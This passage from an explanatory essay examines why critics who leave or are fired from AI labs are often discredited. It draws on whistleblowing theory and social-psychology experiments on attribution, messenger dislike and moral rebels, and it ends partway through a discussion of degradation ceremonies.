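# How AI labs' critics are treated when they speak out: individual and structural explanations

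## The two explanations and the people they are applied to

Since 2020, employees of the leading AI companies have repeatedly had public disputes with their employers. Some resigned and posted their reasons online. Others lost their jobs after raising concerns, then disputed the company's account of why. Most of the complaints are about safety, specifically whether the company does enough to prevent its systems from causing serious harm. People who hear of such a dispute can attribute it to the employee or to the company. The choice matters because a complaint is easy to dismiss when it seems to come from one employee's pessimism or resentment.

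Steven Adler's departure from OpenAI fits both the individual and the structural explanation, and both may be right. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler, who led safety work there, left in late 2024 after four years and announced it on X the following January. In the individual explanation, he gave up his job because he had become frightened. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondered whether humanity would last until his retirement. In the structural explanation, he left a company caught in a race. The same post described "a really bad equilibrium" in which even a lab that wants to be careful has rivals who may cut corners to catch up, so all of them speed up.

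An individual explanation attributes criticism of an employer to the critic's character, mood, beliefs, motives or conduct. A structural explanation attributes the same criticism to features of the organisation, such as its incentives, its rules, how power is distributed inside it or its position among competitors.

Some explanations cite a critic's mood, such as fear in Adler's case, and others cite a motive, such as money. David Robinson, who had overseen safety reports at OpenAI, published an essay in October 2026 on why he had left. One online commenter mocked him as a man who had earned enough in AI to say what he liked about it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Companies often explain a dismissal by the employee's conduct. OpenAI said that three safety researchers whom it fired around the same time, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and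 Mikita Balesni, had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Balesni wrote that they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported both statements. Accounts of why OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 conflict in the same way. The blog post *OpenAI #8* gives both the official reason, a leak of information, and Aschenbrenner's claim that he was fired over a memo about the company's security.

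An individual explanation can be a compliment, as in "She spoke up because she is braver than her colleagues." A structural explanation doesn't always imply that the company acted in bad faith, since the race Adler describes would also push a well-meaning lab to hurry.

### Three questions that get merged

Arguments about critics go wrong when people treat three questions as one: whether the criticism is true, why this person voiced it, and why the organisation produces critics of this kind.

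An example from the management scholars Near and Miceli, in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), helps to distinguish the two explanations. A "disgruntled employee" tells the press that top management refuses to correct flaws in a nuclear power plant. Near and Miceli note that one possible response is to discount the allegation as "sour grapes". But only an inspection of the plant can settle whether it has flaws. Explaining why this employee called a journalist when others who had seen the same thing did not requires knowing something about the employee. If the plant does have flaws, the reasons management left them alone will lie in budgets, deadlines and lines of command. The employee may well be disgruntled and the plant unsafe. Being ignored about the flaws for months could even be why the employee is disgruntled.

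People who sympathise with the critic can just as easily make the reverse mistake. Pressure on a company to cut corners does not prove that it has cut them, and a company could steadily produce critics who are all mistaken. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that it was no surprise if AI companies believed humanity would gain from their winning the race, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". The incentive may explain why people at the companies hold this belief, but it does not refute the belief, just as a critic's shareholding or low spirits do not refute the criticism.

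In practice the questions partly overlap. When outsiders cannot inspect the plant, the reliability of the person who has seen it becomes part of the evidence. This is a reason to ask how accurate a critic has been in the past, but a much weaker reason to ask whether the critic was happy at work.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations can hold together because they answer different comparisons. Kokotajlo's own figures illustrate this. By his count, about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI, and by August 2024 only about 16 of them remained. Those who left and those who stayed had the same chief executive and the same competitors, so the company's situation alone cannot explain why one person went and the next did not. Something about the people must come in, perhaps their convictions, perhaps their savings or a better offer. But a difference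 between individuals is a poor explanation of why a single company lost nearly half of such a group in a matter of months. (Kokotajlo was himself a critic by then, and said that he could not speak to the reasons behind every departure.)

Either explanation could still prove wrong, because the two predict different things about the record. If criticism comes mainly from the person, critics should differ from their colleagues in temperament or past conduct, and colleagues who know the facts should reject what they say. If it comes mainly from the organisation, different kinds of people in similar jobs should make similar complaints, and at similar times, such as shortly before a launch or in the weeks after an accident.

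Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is a first example of such a test. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes his post on X of 8 September 2026, which said both companies were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), posted "Jacob is correct here", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Lichtenberg reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Their agreement is hard to explain by one man's eccentric views. Yet Hubinger stayed, and wrote that he believed Anthropic "is trying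 its best". To explain why he stayed and Coxon left when they agreed about the danger, one has to look at the two individuals.

The structural prediction also has a selection problem. People who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to apply for safety work, so similar complaints from people in similar posts could reflect who took the posts. Prominent sceptics have long suspected something similar. Goldman reported in 2024 that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three leading AI researchers, thought the concern with AI as a threat to humanity was overblown. They and others who agreed also pointed out that much of the money behind that concern had ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways to do good and is a major funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI.

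Complaints from outside the safety teams help distinguish the two possibilities. Coxon's is one example, because he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. But a worried person can also take a job in pretraining.

Timing is the other check, because if critics speak out from a gloomy temperament, their complaints should not rise and fall with product launches. Jan Leike, who headed alignment at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (2024). More than two years later, Robinson made a similar complaint about the same company's rush from launch to launch. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with public farewells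 in one week of February 2026. They included Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who resigned on 9 February. Their reasons varied, though, and one public exit may encourage the next.

A critic's fame does not predict which explanation people apply to them. According to Lichtenberg, Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical post by Leike had drawn 6.1 million.

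Open agreement from colleagues who still work at the company is good evidence for a critic's claims, since they have something to lose by speaking. Silence is much weaker evidence, because colleagues may stay quiet either because they disagree or because they agree and want to keep their jobs.

### Whistleblowing, exit and voice

Dissent is a member's disagreement with what an organisation does. Whistleblowing is a narrower term, which Near and Miceli define as the disclosure, by present or former members, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and so has to get someone who has it to act. Their definition covers a report to an ombudsman inside the organisation as well as a call to a newspaper, although other scholars had kept the word for complaints that go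 outside. It excludes suggestions for improving something one dislikes.

Whether a critic counts as a whistleblower therefore depends largely on the word "illegitimate". Near and Miceli take it from the sociologist Max Weber, who held that an organisation's authority to do something depends on its members and society accepting that it may. A lab can face a complaint of illegitimacy without breaking any law. According to The Next Web's summary, Coxon argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful systems, which is a claim about legitimacy in almost exactly Weber's sense. An employee who says only that the company should test its next model for another month is a dissenter, but probably not a whistleblower on this definition.

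Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as four decisions in sequence. A member of an organisation decides whether an activity is wrong and then whether to report it, and the organisation decides whether to stop the activity and then whether to punish the member. They suggested that the member's decisions depend partly on personal traits, such as high self-esteem, and partly on circumstances, such as known complaint channels and other job options. They thought the decision to punish depends partly on how badly the organisation needs the person. These were proposals drawn from what they called a sparse empirical literature, but they show that one theory can include both individual and structural explanations.

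The economist Albert Hirschman supplied another pair of terms in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). His later article *Exit and voice* (2008) defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice. In Hirschman's article *Exit, Voice, and the State*, voice belongs to people who complain while they remain members. A resignation letter on X doesn't fit that version well, because its writer has already left. It fits *Exit and voice* better, since Hirschman says outright there that exit and voice do not exclude each other.

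Hirschman recalled in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a later article that shares his book's title, that he had thought exit generally required no sacrifice unless the member felt loyal, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. People who speak out after leaving an AI company can lose a great deal more. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he declined to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

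A critic who seems disgruntled may also have started out as a loyal employee. Near and Miceli cite case studies in which most corporate whistleblowers had thought of themselves as very loyal. These whistleblowers raised their concerns internally, were rebuffed and punished, and only then went public. Near and Miceli expected a whistleblower's loyalty to fall during this process. The public, which meets the critic at the end, may then see bitterness and mistake it for the cause of the complaint.

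### The labs and the cases

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Its safety teams study, test for and try to reduce the dangers of the lab's own models. Some of this work is on how people could keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems able to do most economically valuable work, and some is on the next product. Robinson handled the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Near and Miceli describe a similar position. Auditors and others in "overseer" roles, they write, may have an official duty to report wrongdoing and yet come under unofficial pressure to keep quiet. Finding dangers is part of a safety researcher's job, so reporting one is not by itself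 a sign of a grievance.

Outsiders depend on these people because the labs hold most of the relevant facts. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies had substantial non-public information about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, but only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

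Official requests do not always get outsiders the information they want. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had "failed to release the logs" he had requested after security incidents involving its models. Outside experts sometimes get access. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate one of those incidents, and METR published a detailed report, but it relied on OpenAI for access.

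The cases below include only people whose disputes became public. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Leike and left in the same month, is missing because he had not publicly criticised the company's approach, as Nolan noted in early 2025. Employees who complained internally and got a satisfactory answer are also missing, and nobody knows how many there are. *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, cites an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Robinson left the week before his essay came out.

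| Date | Critic and company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 and February 2021 | Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, Google | Gebru left, fired by her account and resigned by Google's; Google later fired Mitchell |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Resigned |
| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | OpenAI fired him |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Resigned and criticised the company on X |
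| 9 February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Resigned with a public letter |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Announced his resignation on X |
| October 2026 | Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | News broke that OpenAI had fired them; they published a letter in reply |
| 3 October 2026 | David Robinson, OpenAI | Explained his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic* |

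## Why observers explain criticism by the critic's character

Almost everyone who reads a resignation letter from an AI company is judging a stranger by one act and cannot check the facts behind it. Social psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1960s. The usual textbook lesson is that people overrate character and underrate circumstances, which would explain why they so readily attribute dissent to the critic's character. Parts of that lesson have held up, but one famous part has not. Other experiments suggest more specific reasons why people turn against a critic, such as dislike of bad news or discomfort when a colleague refuses to do something they themselves agreed to do. Nearly all of this research took place in laboratories or online, often with students and with little at stake, so applying any of it to AI labs is an inference.

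### Assigned essays and a lopsided quiz

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested how far people allow for the fact that someone had to say what they said. They gave 51 students at Duke University a 200-word essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. Some readers learned that the exam question had let the writer choose a side, and others that it had assigned one. They then filled in an opinion questionnaire as they thought the writer would. Scores could range from 10 (fiercely against Castro) to 70 (firmly for him). A second experiment, with 97 students, presented the essay as a draft speech for a college debate.

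| Average attitude that readers attributed to the writer | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answer, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam answer, side assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate speech, writer chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate speech, side assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

The readers made some allowance for the assignment, which halved the gap in both experiments, but they still judged a writer assigned to defend Castro much friendlier to him than a writer assigned to attack him. Inattention does not explain the remaining gap, because readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech in the second experiment agreed that the debater had had very little choice. The gap remained even when readers had just written an assigned speech themselves.

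Jones and Harris considered reasons why inferring a speaker's beliefs from an assigned position might be sensible. A debater who hates a position can quit the team, and fluent arguments for Castro suggest some familiarity with the case for him. Their third experiment partly addressed the point about fluency. In it, 125 men heard a taped speech for or against racial segregation by a speaker who had just received a list of ready-made arguments, and they still inferred his beliefs from the side he took. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that retested 28 published findings at dozens of sites, included an assigned-essay study about capital punishment and found the same basic pattern.

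The finding about assigned essays applies less well to AI critics, because an employee who resigns has chosen to. In the theory Jones and Harris used, an act reveals most about a person when it is both free and unexpected. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement was both, so a reader can soundly infer that he meant what he said. The experiments also measured only what readers thought a writer believed, not whether they went on to judge the writer unstable or vain.

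The error that Jones and Harris found is more likely to affect judgements of the people who stay. An employee who praises the company, or says nothing, has a salary and shares to think of, and perhaps a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids even true criticism. An audience that takes this employee's silence for contentment makes the same mistake as the Duke students. A critic also makes it by blaming a lab's haste on greedy executives without considering the race between labs that Adler described.

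Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz published another well-known demonstration in 1977. They randomly assigned students to be questioner or contestant in a general-knowledge quiz, and had the questioners write hard questions on subjects they knew. Contestants answered four in ten correctly, according to 1cademy's *Quizmaster Study Findings*. Afterwards, both the contestants and the people watching rated the questioners' general knowledge higher than the contestants', although the questioners did not rate their own knowledge higher. Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, got the same result in Australia but suspected that contestants were following a norm of modesty. That explains the contestants' ratings better than the onlookers', because the onlookers were not rating themselves.

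A company in a public dispute has something like the questioner's advantage, because it holds the test results and internal messages and decides which to release. A former employee bound by confidentiality has to stay vague about the points that would settle the dispute. If audiences behave like the onlookers at the quiz, they will see a well-informed company and a vague critic, and attribute the difference to how competent each side is.

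In 1987, the psychologist David Funder objected to drawing large conclusions from experiments like these. He argued that a judgment that counts as an error in an experiment is not necessarily a mistake about people in ordinary life. Outside the laboratory, people who ask hard questions often do know more, and people who defend Castro usually like him. Inferring beliefs from statements usually works, and fails mainly when someone has a strong hidden reason to speak or keep quiet.

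### What survives of the actor–observer difference

In 1972, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's actions by stable traits. If they were right, a critic and an audience would disagree about why the critic spoke, because the critic would attribute it to the company and the audience would attribute it to the critic's character. For decades, textbooks treated this actor–observer difference as settled.

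Bertram Malle then pooled the results of 173 studies in a 2006 meta-analysis. The average difference between how people explain their own behavior and how they explain other people's was between −0.015 and 0.095 on the scale called *d*, which measures the gap between two averages relative to the typical spread within each group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Malle, Knobe and Nelson reported in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007) that the average was zero after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This doesn't affect the Castro result, which concerned only how people judge others.

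Some exceptions to the average could matter for dissent. The difference appeared when people explained negative events and reversed for positive ones. It also appeared when the experimenters portrayed the person as highly unusual. A protest resignation is a negative event for the company, and news coverage tends to present the person who resigned as unusual. The classic pattern may therefore hold for critics even though it fails in general, but the studies that found these exceptions were not about critics.

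Malle and colleagues thought the division into person and situation was the problem, so they sorted explanations differently. Suppose an engineer resigns over a rushed launch. "She left because the tests weren't finished" gives her reason much as she would. "She left because she thought the tests weren't finished" gives the same reason but distances the speaker from it. "She left because she wanted to make a point" cites a desire instead of a belief. "She left because she's a worrier" names a background factor that may have led to her reasons, rather than one of the reasons themselves, and she need not have thought about it.

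Across nine studies, with more than 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations, three differences between actors and observers were reliable:

| Compared with people explaining their own actions, observers ... | Size (*d*) |
|---|---|
| gave fewer reasons and more background causes | 0.69 |
| gave fewer beliefs and more desires, when they did give reasons | 0.40 |
| more often added "she thinks" or a similar verb to a belief | 0.45 |
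| mentioned more personality traits | 0.09, not statistically significant |

So observers tend to leave out the other person's thinking, but they do not cite traits noticeably more than actors do. This result is weaker and odder than the textbook one, and it does not show that observers favour individual explanations, because background causes include circumstances as well as personality. Someone who says "he resigned because the labs are in a race" has given a structural explanation but may still have left out the critic's own reasons.

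One of the experiments suggests why observers leave reasons out. Strangers listened to a recording of someone telling a story, then answered the same questions as the speaker about why the speaker had acted that way. Ordinarily the speakers gave many more reasons than the strangers (*d* = 1.03). When the experimenters asked strangers to make the speaker look good, the difference shrank to 0.20. These strangers knew nothing extra, but they worked harder at guessing what the speaker had been thinking. The experiment had only 29 pairs of speaker and stranger, and the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, in two other studies, knowing the person well did not close the gap. A reader with no wish to see a critic in a good light will probably not make the effort to work out the critic's reasons. Robinson's essay gave his reasons in his own words, so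 readers didn't have to guess them, though they could still ignore them.

Observers were less likely to use verbs like "she thinks" if they had been present at the event. They then left them out about as often as the actors did, presumably because they had seen the same facts. Hubinger's response to Coxon, "Jacob is correct here", also leaves the verb out. A journalist who writes that a critic "believes" the safety tests were inadequate has a good reason to use the verb, since the journalist usually cannot check the claim. Readers may still get the impression that the problem exists only in the critic's mind.

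### Dislike of the person who brings bad news

Safety staff spend much of their time telling colleagues things those colleagues would rather not hear. John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, ran eleven experiments on how delivering unwelcome news affects the way people see the messenger. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won an extra $2, and a colleague read the number out. Warren (2019), in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality*, recounts for the British Psychological Society that participants who lost found the colleague less likeable than winners did, even though the colleague had only read out the number.

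The dislike was specific to the messenger. In a scenario about a skin biopsy, participants who imagined a bad result thought less of the nurse who delivered it, but not of another nurse who was there to book the next appointment. John and colleagues could not attribute the effect to participants disagreeing with what they heard. They traced it partly to a wish to make sense of chance, which leads people to blame the messenger when no one caused the bad luck. Surprise made the dislike stronger. Participants who imagined a three-hour flight delay were particularly hard on the airline employee who announced it if another plane had taken their departure slot, which was unfair and unexpected.

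Participants also suspected the motives of the messengers they disliked. In one experiment, they could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline of the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Warren reports that those who guessed wrong said the assistant who told them so had hoped they would lose, although the assistant had no influence over the newspaper. In another experiment, participants also saw bearers of bad news as less competent. Participants disliked messengers less when they knew the messengers meant well.

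The closest parallel in an AI lab is a tester who reports, a week before a launch, that the model has failed a safety check. The tester did not cause the failure, the news is unwelcome and probably unexpected, and the product team has a deadline. The team could easily come to think of the tester as negative or obstructive, long before any public dispute. Months later, the same colleagues might sincerely say the tester had always been difficult.

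A critic who publishes a warning is more responsible for it than a mere messenger would be, because it is partly the critic's own judgement and the critic chose to publish it. Listeners may also have ordinary reasons to disagree with the warning, and dislike of the critic would add to those. A warning about AI is bad news only to some readers. Those who already distrust the companies may welcome it as confirmation, and the experiments give no reason to expect them to dislike the critic.

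### Why colleagues who stay may feel judged

Unlike the messenger in these studies, an employee who resigns on principle at least implicitly comments on the listeners' behavior, because the colleagues who remain are still doing the work that the employee thought wrong. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, set up this situation in four studies. In the first, some participants made a speech against their own views and then learned that someone else had refused on principle. They disliked the refuser, while people who had not had to make the speech preferred the refuser to someone who had gone along with it.

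*Do-gooder derogation* (2011), a manuscript by Julia Minson and Benoît Monin, describes another of the four studies, which used a line-up of burglary suspects in which the obvious culprit was the only Black man. Participants judged a supposed earlier participant who had either accused the Black suspect or refused to choose and called the task "offensive". Observers liked the one who refused, but participants who had already accused the Black suspect themselves disliked him. Both groups saw the same behaviour and differed only in what they themselves had just done.

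The resentment seems to come from expecting a rebuke, even when the refuser accuses nobody. Participants who had made the accusation disliked the refuser because they thought the refuser would dislike them, and the effect weakened when they had a chance to affirm something they valued about themselves.

Monin (2007) offers an explanation of why other people's good behavior can make us uncomfortable. People compare their opinions with other people's to find out what is right, and their abilities to find out how good they are. A moral act can prompt both comparisons. Someone whose friend spends her evenings at a soup kitchen may wonder whether volunteering is the right thing to do, or whether they lack the will to do what they already know is right. The second thought is much more uncomfortable. A colleague's resignation can raise either question. An engineer may ask whether the colleague is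 right about the danger, or may agree about the danger and wonder whether staying on is weakness. The engineer can avoid both questions by deciding that the colleague is self-righteous or was never much good at the job.

Minson and Monin (2012), in *Do Gooder Derogation*, found the same reaction to vegetarians, a group that most people meet regularly. They asked meat eaters what words came to mind about vegetarians, and 47% volunteered negative ones. The words were more negative among participants who expected vegetarians to think themselves morally superior. In a second study, participants who first had to say how vegetarians would judge them rated vegetarians lower than participants who did the rating first. The first study found only a correlation, so the second is better evidence that the expected reproach partly causes the negative reaction.

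People who refuse to go along with something don't always lose their colleagues' goodwill. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) point out that research on punishment suggests objecting can earn goodwill, since it can remind everyone of values they share. In their three experiments, people who objected to a dubious practice tended to seem less warm than people who complied, but the difference was smaller when the objector held formal authority, because others expect a person in charge to object. If the same pattern holds at AI labs, a head of alignment such as Leike could object and lose less goodwill than a junior tester would.

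According to this research, colleagues who did similar work and stayed should resent the person who left, while the public, which had no part in the work, should admire that person. This prediction is more precise than one based on a general tendency to explain behavior by character. The wide spread of Coxon's post is at least compatible with public admiration, although many people may have shared it to disagree. His colleagues' reactions fit less well, since Hubinger and Benton had stayed and still backed him. But only colleagues willing to speak publicly are on record, and any resentment inside the company would be much less visible.

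### When an insider becomes an outsider

Groups accept criticism more readily from their own members than from outsiders. In *"It's OK if we say it, but you can't"* (2002), Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson had Australians read unflattering remarks about Australians, changing only the speaker's nationality. Readers were more offended, and agreed less, when the speaker was a foreigner. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. Praise did not show the same pattern, so readers were not simply responding less favorably to everything a foreigner said.

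In 2004, Hornsey and Imani found that insiders got a better hearing because listeners thought they wanted to improve the group, not because they knew more about it. Giving some of the foreign critics in the study long experience of Australia did not help them. Also in 2004, Hornsey, Trembath and Gunthorpe found in *"You can criticize because you care"* that a critic's attachment to the group helped because listeners took an attached critic to mean well. Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor reported in 2013 that people rejected outside critics whether their arguments were strong or weak.

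An employee who resigns keeps their knowledge of the company but gives up their membership in it, and these results suggest that membership matters more to how colleagues receive criticism. To remaining colleagues, the same complaint about rushed testing could sound like concern for the company before the resignation and like an attack on it a few days later. Leaving for a rival lab would presumably make this worse, as would a company statement that the critic broke its rules on confidential information, because each casts doubt on whether the critic cares about the company. Loyal service beforehand may count for little once colleagues no longer regard the critic as one of them.

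The effect applies to members of the group being criticized. Most readers of a resignation letter do not work at an AI company, and may still see a former employee as a credible insider. Investors, enthusiastic users and employees of other labs are somewhere in between, and may side with "AI people" against someone who now sounds like an opponent of AI. Nationality is also a poor model for employment in one respect, because people seldom stop being Australian, while everyone at a lab knows colleagues who left on good terms. Leaving by itself therefore need not make anyone an outsider.

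### Attacks on the person and belief in the claim

Most of these experiments measured how much people liked the critic, but people can dislike a critic and still believe the criticism. John and colleagues worried that patients might ignore useful advice from a doctor they disliked for delivering a bad diagnosis. The $2 draw could not test this, because nobody doubted the number.

Ralph Barnes and colleagues tested how attacks on scientists affect people's belief in their claims in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (*PLOS ONE*, 2018). An ad hominem attack targets the person who makes a claim instead of the claim itself. The researchers had 439 college students, and 199 adults in a second experiment, read scientific claims and rate their attitude to each. Each claim came with a criticism of the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both.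 Attacks on the scientist could lower support for a claim about as much as criticism of the evidence did. Alleging that the scientist had a conflict of interest could lower support as much as alleging outright fraud.

The readers were not merely gullible, since fraud is an excellent reason to doubt a result and a conflict of interest is some reason, though how much weight it deserves is a hard question. It is more striking that readers distinguished so little between the two. The study also included no reply on the scientist's behalf, so its conditions favored the attacker more than a public argument usually would.

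A critic from an AI lab is probably more exposed than these scientists were. Other researchers can in principle repeat a published experiment, but outsiders often have only the critic's word for what happened inside a company before a launch. OpenAI's statement that Wang, Korbak and Balesni had broken its rules on sensitive information is an allegation of misconduct, and a company that makes one can expect demands for proof. The sceptics who pointed in 2024 to effective altruist money behind worries about AI were suggesting something nearer to a conflict of interest, which is much easier to allege and requires no broken rule. If the result of Barnes and colleagues applies to AI critics, suggesting a conflict of interest could reduce belief in a critic's claims as much as alleging misconduct. A critic who answers a lab's safety claims by remarking on how much its executives stand to earn could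 reduce belief in those claims in the same way.

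## How organisations discredit employees who dissent

Discrediting a critic means lowering an audience's trust in them so that their criticism counts for less, whether or not anyone answers it. In the experiments on attribution and personal attacks, people judged a stranger within minutes. An employer trying to discredit a critic can take months, and has personnel files, lawyers and the power to dismiss.

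Sociologists and organisation researchers have described parts of this process since the 1950s, and their accounts combine into six steps. First, an employee makes a complaint. Managers turn their attention from the complaint to the employee, then assemble a record of the employee's faults. The organisation applies an official label, such as "poor performer" or "in breach of policy". Colleagues withdraw from the employee, and finally the label reaches the press and possible future employers. Real cases skip steps or follow a different order. Managers can take part without intending to discredit anyone, since a manager who finds a complaint unreasonable may sincerely wonder what is wrong with the person making it.

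### From the complaint to the complainant

The political scientist C. Fred Alford sat in on a support group for whistleblowers for about a year, as he recalled in Maryland Today's *Citizens, Not Just Members of an Organization*. The research led to his book *Whistleblowers* (2001). He first wanted to know what makes whistleblowers different from other people. By the time of his article *What Makes Whistleblowers So Threatening?* (2015), he had spoken to almost a hundred of them and decided he should instead ask why organisations react to them as they do.

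Many of his interviewees could not get their employers to discuss what they had reported. "And they wouldn't talk to me about not talking about it," said one, whose managers wanted to know only why he had gone outside normal channels. Any answer to that question would be about the employee, not what he had reported. Some of the whistleblowers bitterly called the next step "nuts and sluts", in which the organisation finds the critic emotionally unstable or morally suspect and does not address the allegation.

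An organisation can fairly ask how an employee made a complaint, because someone who reports a real problem may also have broken a reasonable rule. Asking becomes a way of discrediting the employee when the organisation does it instead of investigating the problem.

Managers can discredit an employee for complaining only if they know who complained. Peer Jacob Svenkerud, a senior vice president at Norway's national lottery, privately revealed wrongdoing there and then stayed in his job as a confidential informant. For 29 months he helped write the lottery's public response to his own revelations, according to Svenkerud, Sørnes and Browning in *Whistleblowing, Communication and Consequences*. While his identity was secret, nobody could respond to the allegations by attacking him.

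### Assembling a record

In *The dynamics of employee dissent*, Martin and Rifkin describe how managers search an outspoken employee's file for complaints, sometimes many years old, and use them to justify a reprimand or a demotion. Most people who have worked somewhere for ten years have something unflattering in their file. Managers may also give the employee far too much work, or almost none, and either makes a poor review more likely.

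Alford told Maryland Today that, among the people he had talked to, the average time between the complaint and the firing was two years. In the meantime, employers transferred them, wrote false efficiency reports about them or moved their offices into closets. He thought employers used the delay to separate the firing from the complaint.

Jennifer Long, who worked for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, testified to Congress about abuses there. The Australian researcher Brian Martin retells her story in a review of Alford's book. When she returned to work, one manager after another told her that she was not a team player. Although the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee had warned the agency not to retaliate, her office spent the next year documenting 33 alleged shortcomings, including that she did not write neatly in her appointment book, and then fired her.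 The senator and the head of the IRS were furious and stepped in to protect her. Alford believed her supervisors must have known they were risking their own jobs and "just couldn't stand it", which suggests they acted more out of anger than strategy.

All 33 entries may have been accurate, but an accurate list still misleads if nobody checked the handwriting in anyone else's appointment book. A poor performer who expects dismissal, however, has a reason to complain, since doing so may offer some protection. The dates help tell these cases apart, because criticism that begins only after the complaint is more suspicious than criticism that came before it. This is why experienced advisers tell potential whistleblowers to collect their good reviews before they speak, as Martin and Rifkin note.

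### An offer to leave quietly

An employer may prefer that the critic accept defeat quietly. The sociologist Erving Goffman (1952), in *On Cooling the Mark Out*, borrowed a term for this from confidence tricksters. After they take money from their victim, the "mark", one of them sometimes stays behind to console him so that he will not go to the police. In Goffman's account, much of the mark's pain comes from discovering that he is not as shrewd as he had thought. The consoler, or "cooler", offers him another way to see himself.

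Goffman argued that employers do much the same for people they dismiss or pass over. They may offer a transfer or a grander title with less to do, let the person shout at the boss, or delay the decision until the person is used to the idea. They may also pay compensation or agree to call a dismissal a resignation. One of his examples is an honest policeman whose superiors send him to a lonely beat.

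The policeman is closer to a whistleblower than most of Goffman's marks, who have failed at something. Critics get similar offers even when they have not failed at their jobs. According to Martin and Rifkin, most settlements with whistleblowers contain a silencing clause, which forbids them to discuss the dispute, the settlement's terms or the clause itself. Kokotajlo turned down a similar deal when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement.

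In Goffman's scheme, people who refuse to cool out may complain to a higher authority, break down, or set up a rival organisation. They may also stay in the job but "turn sour", doing what it formally requires without any goodwill. A manager who sees any of these reactions without knowing what led to it could easily conclude that the employee had been difficult from the start.

Goffman also noticed how people who console others protect themselves from guilt. Staff who handle customers' complaints, he wrote, tell themselves that a complaint is "a sign of bile, not a sign of injury". Personnel managers have at least as much reason to think this way about an employee they are easing out, so they may believe the individual explanation before they offer it to anyone else.

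### The announcement

When a dismissal becomes public, the employer has to explain it. In *Conditions of Successful Degradation Ceremonies* (1956), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel examined what a speaker must do to lower someone's standing in a group. He was interested in denunciations that change a person's "total" identity, by which he meant the group's view of the motives behind everything the person does. After a successful denunciation, the group thinks that the colleague was never decent, rather than that a decent colleague did something bad, and it reinterprets years of ordinary behaviour to fit.

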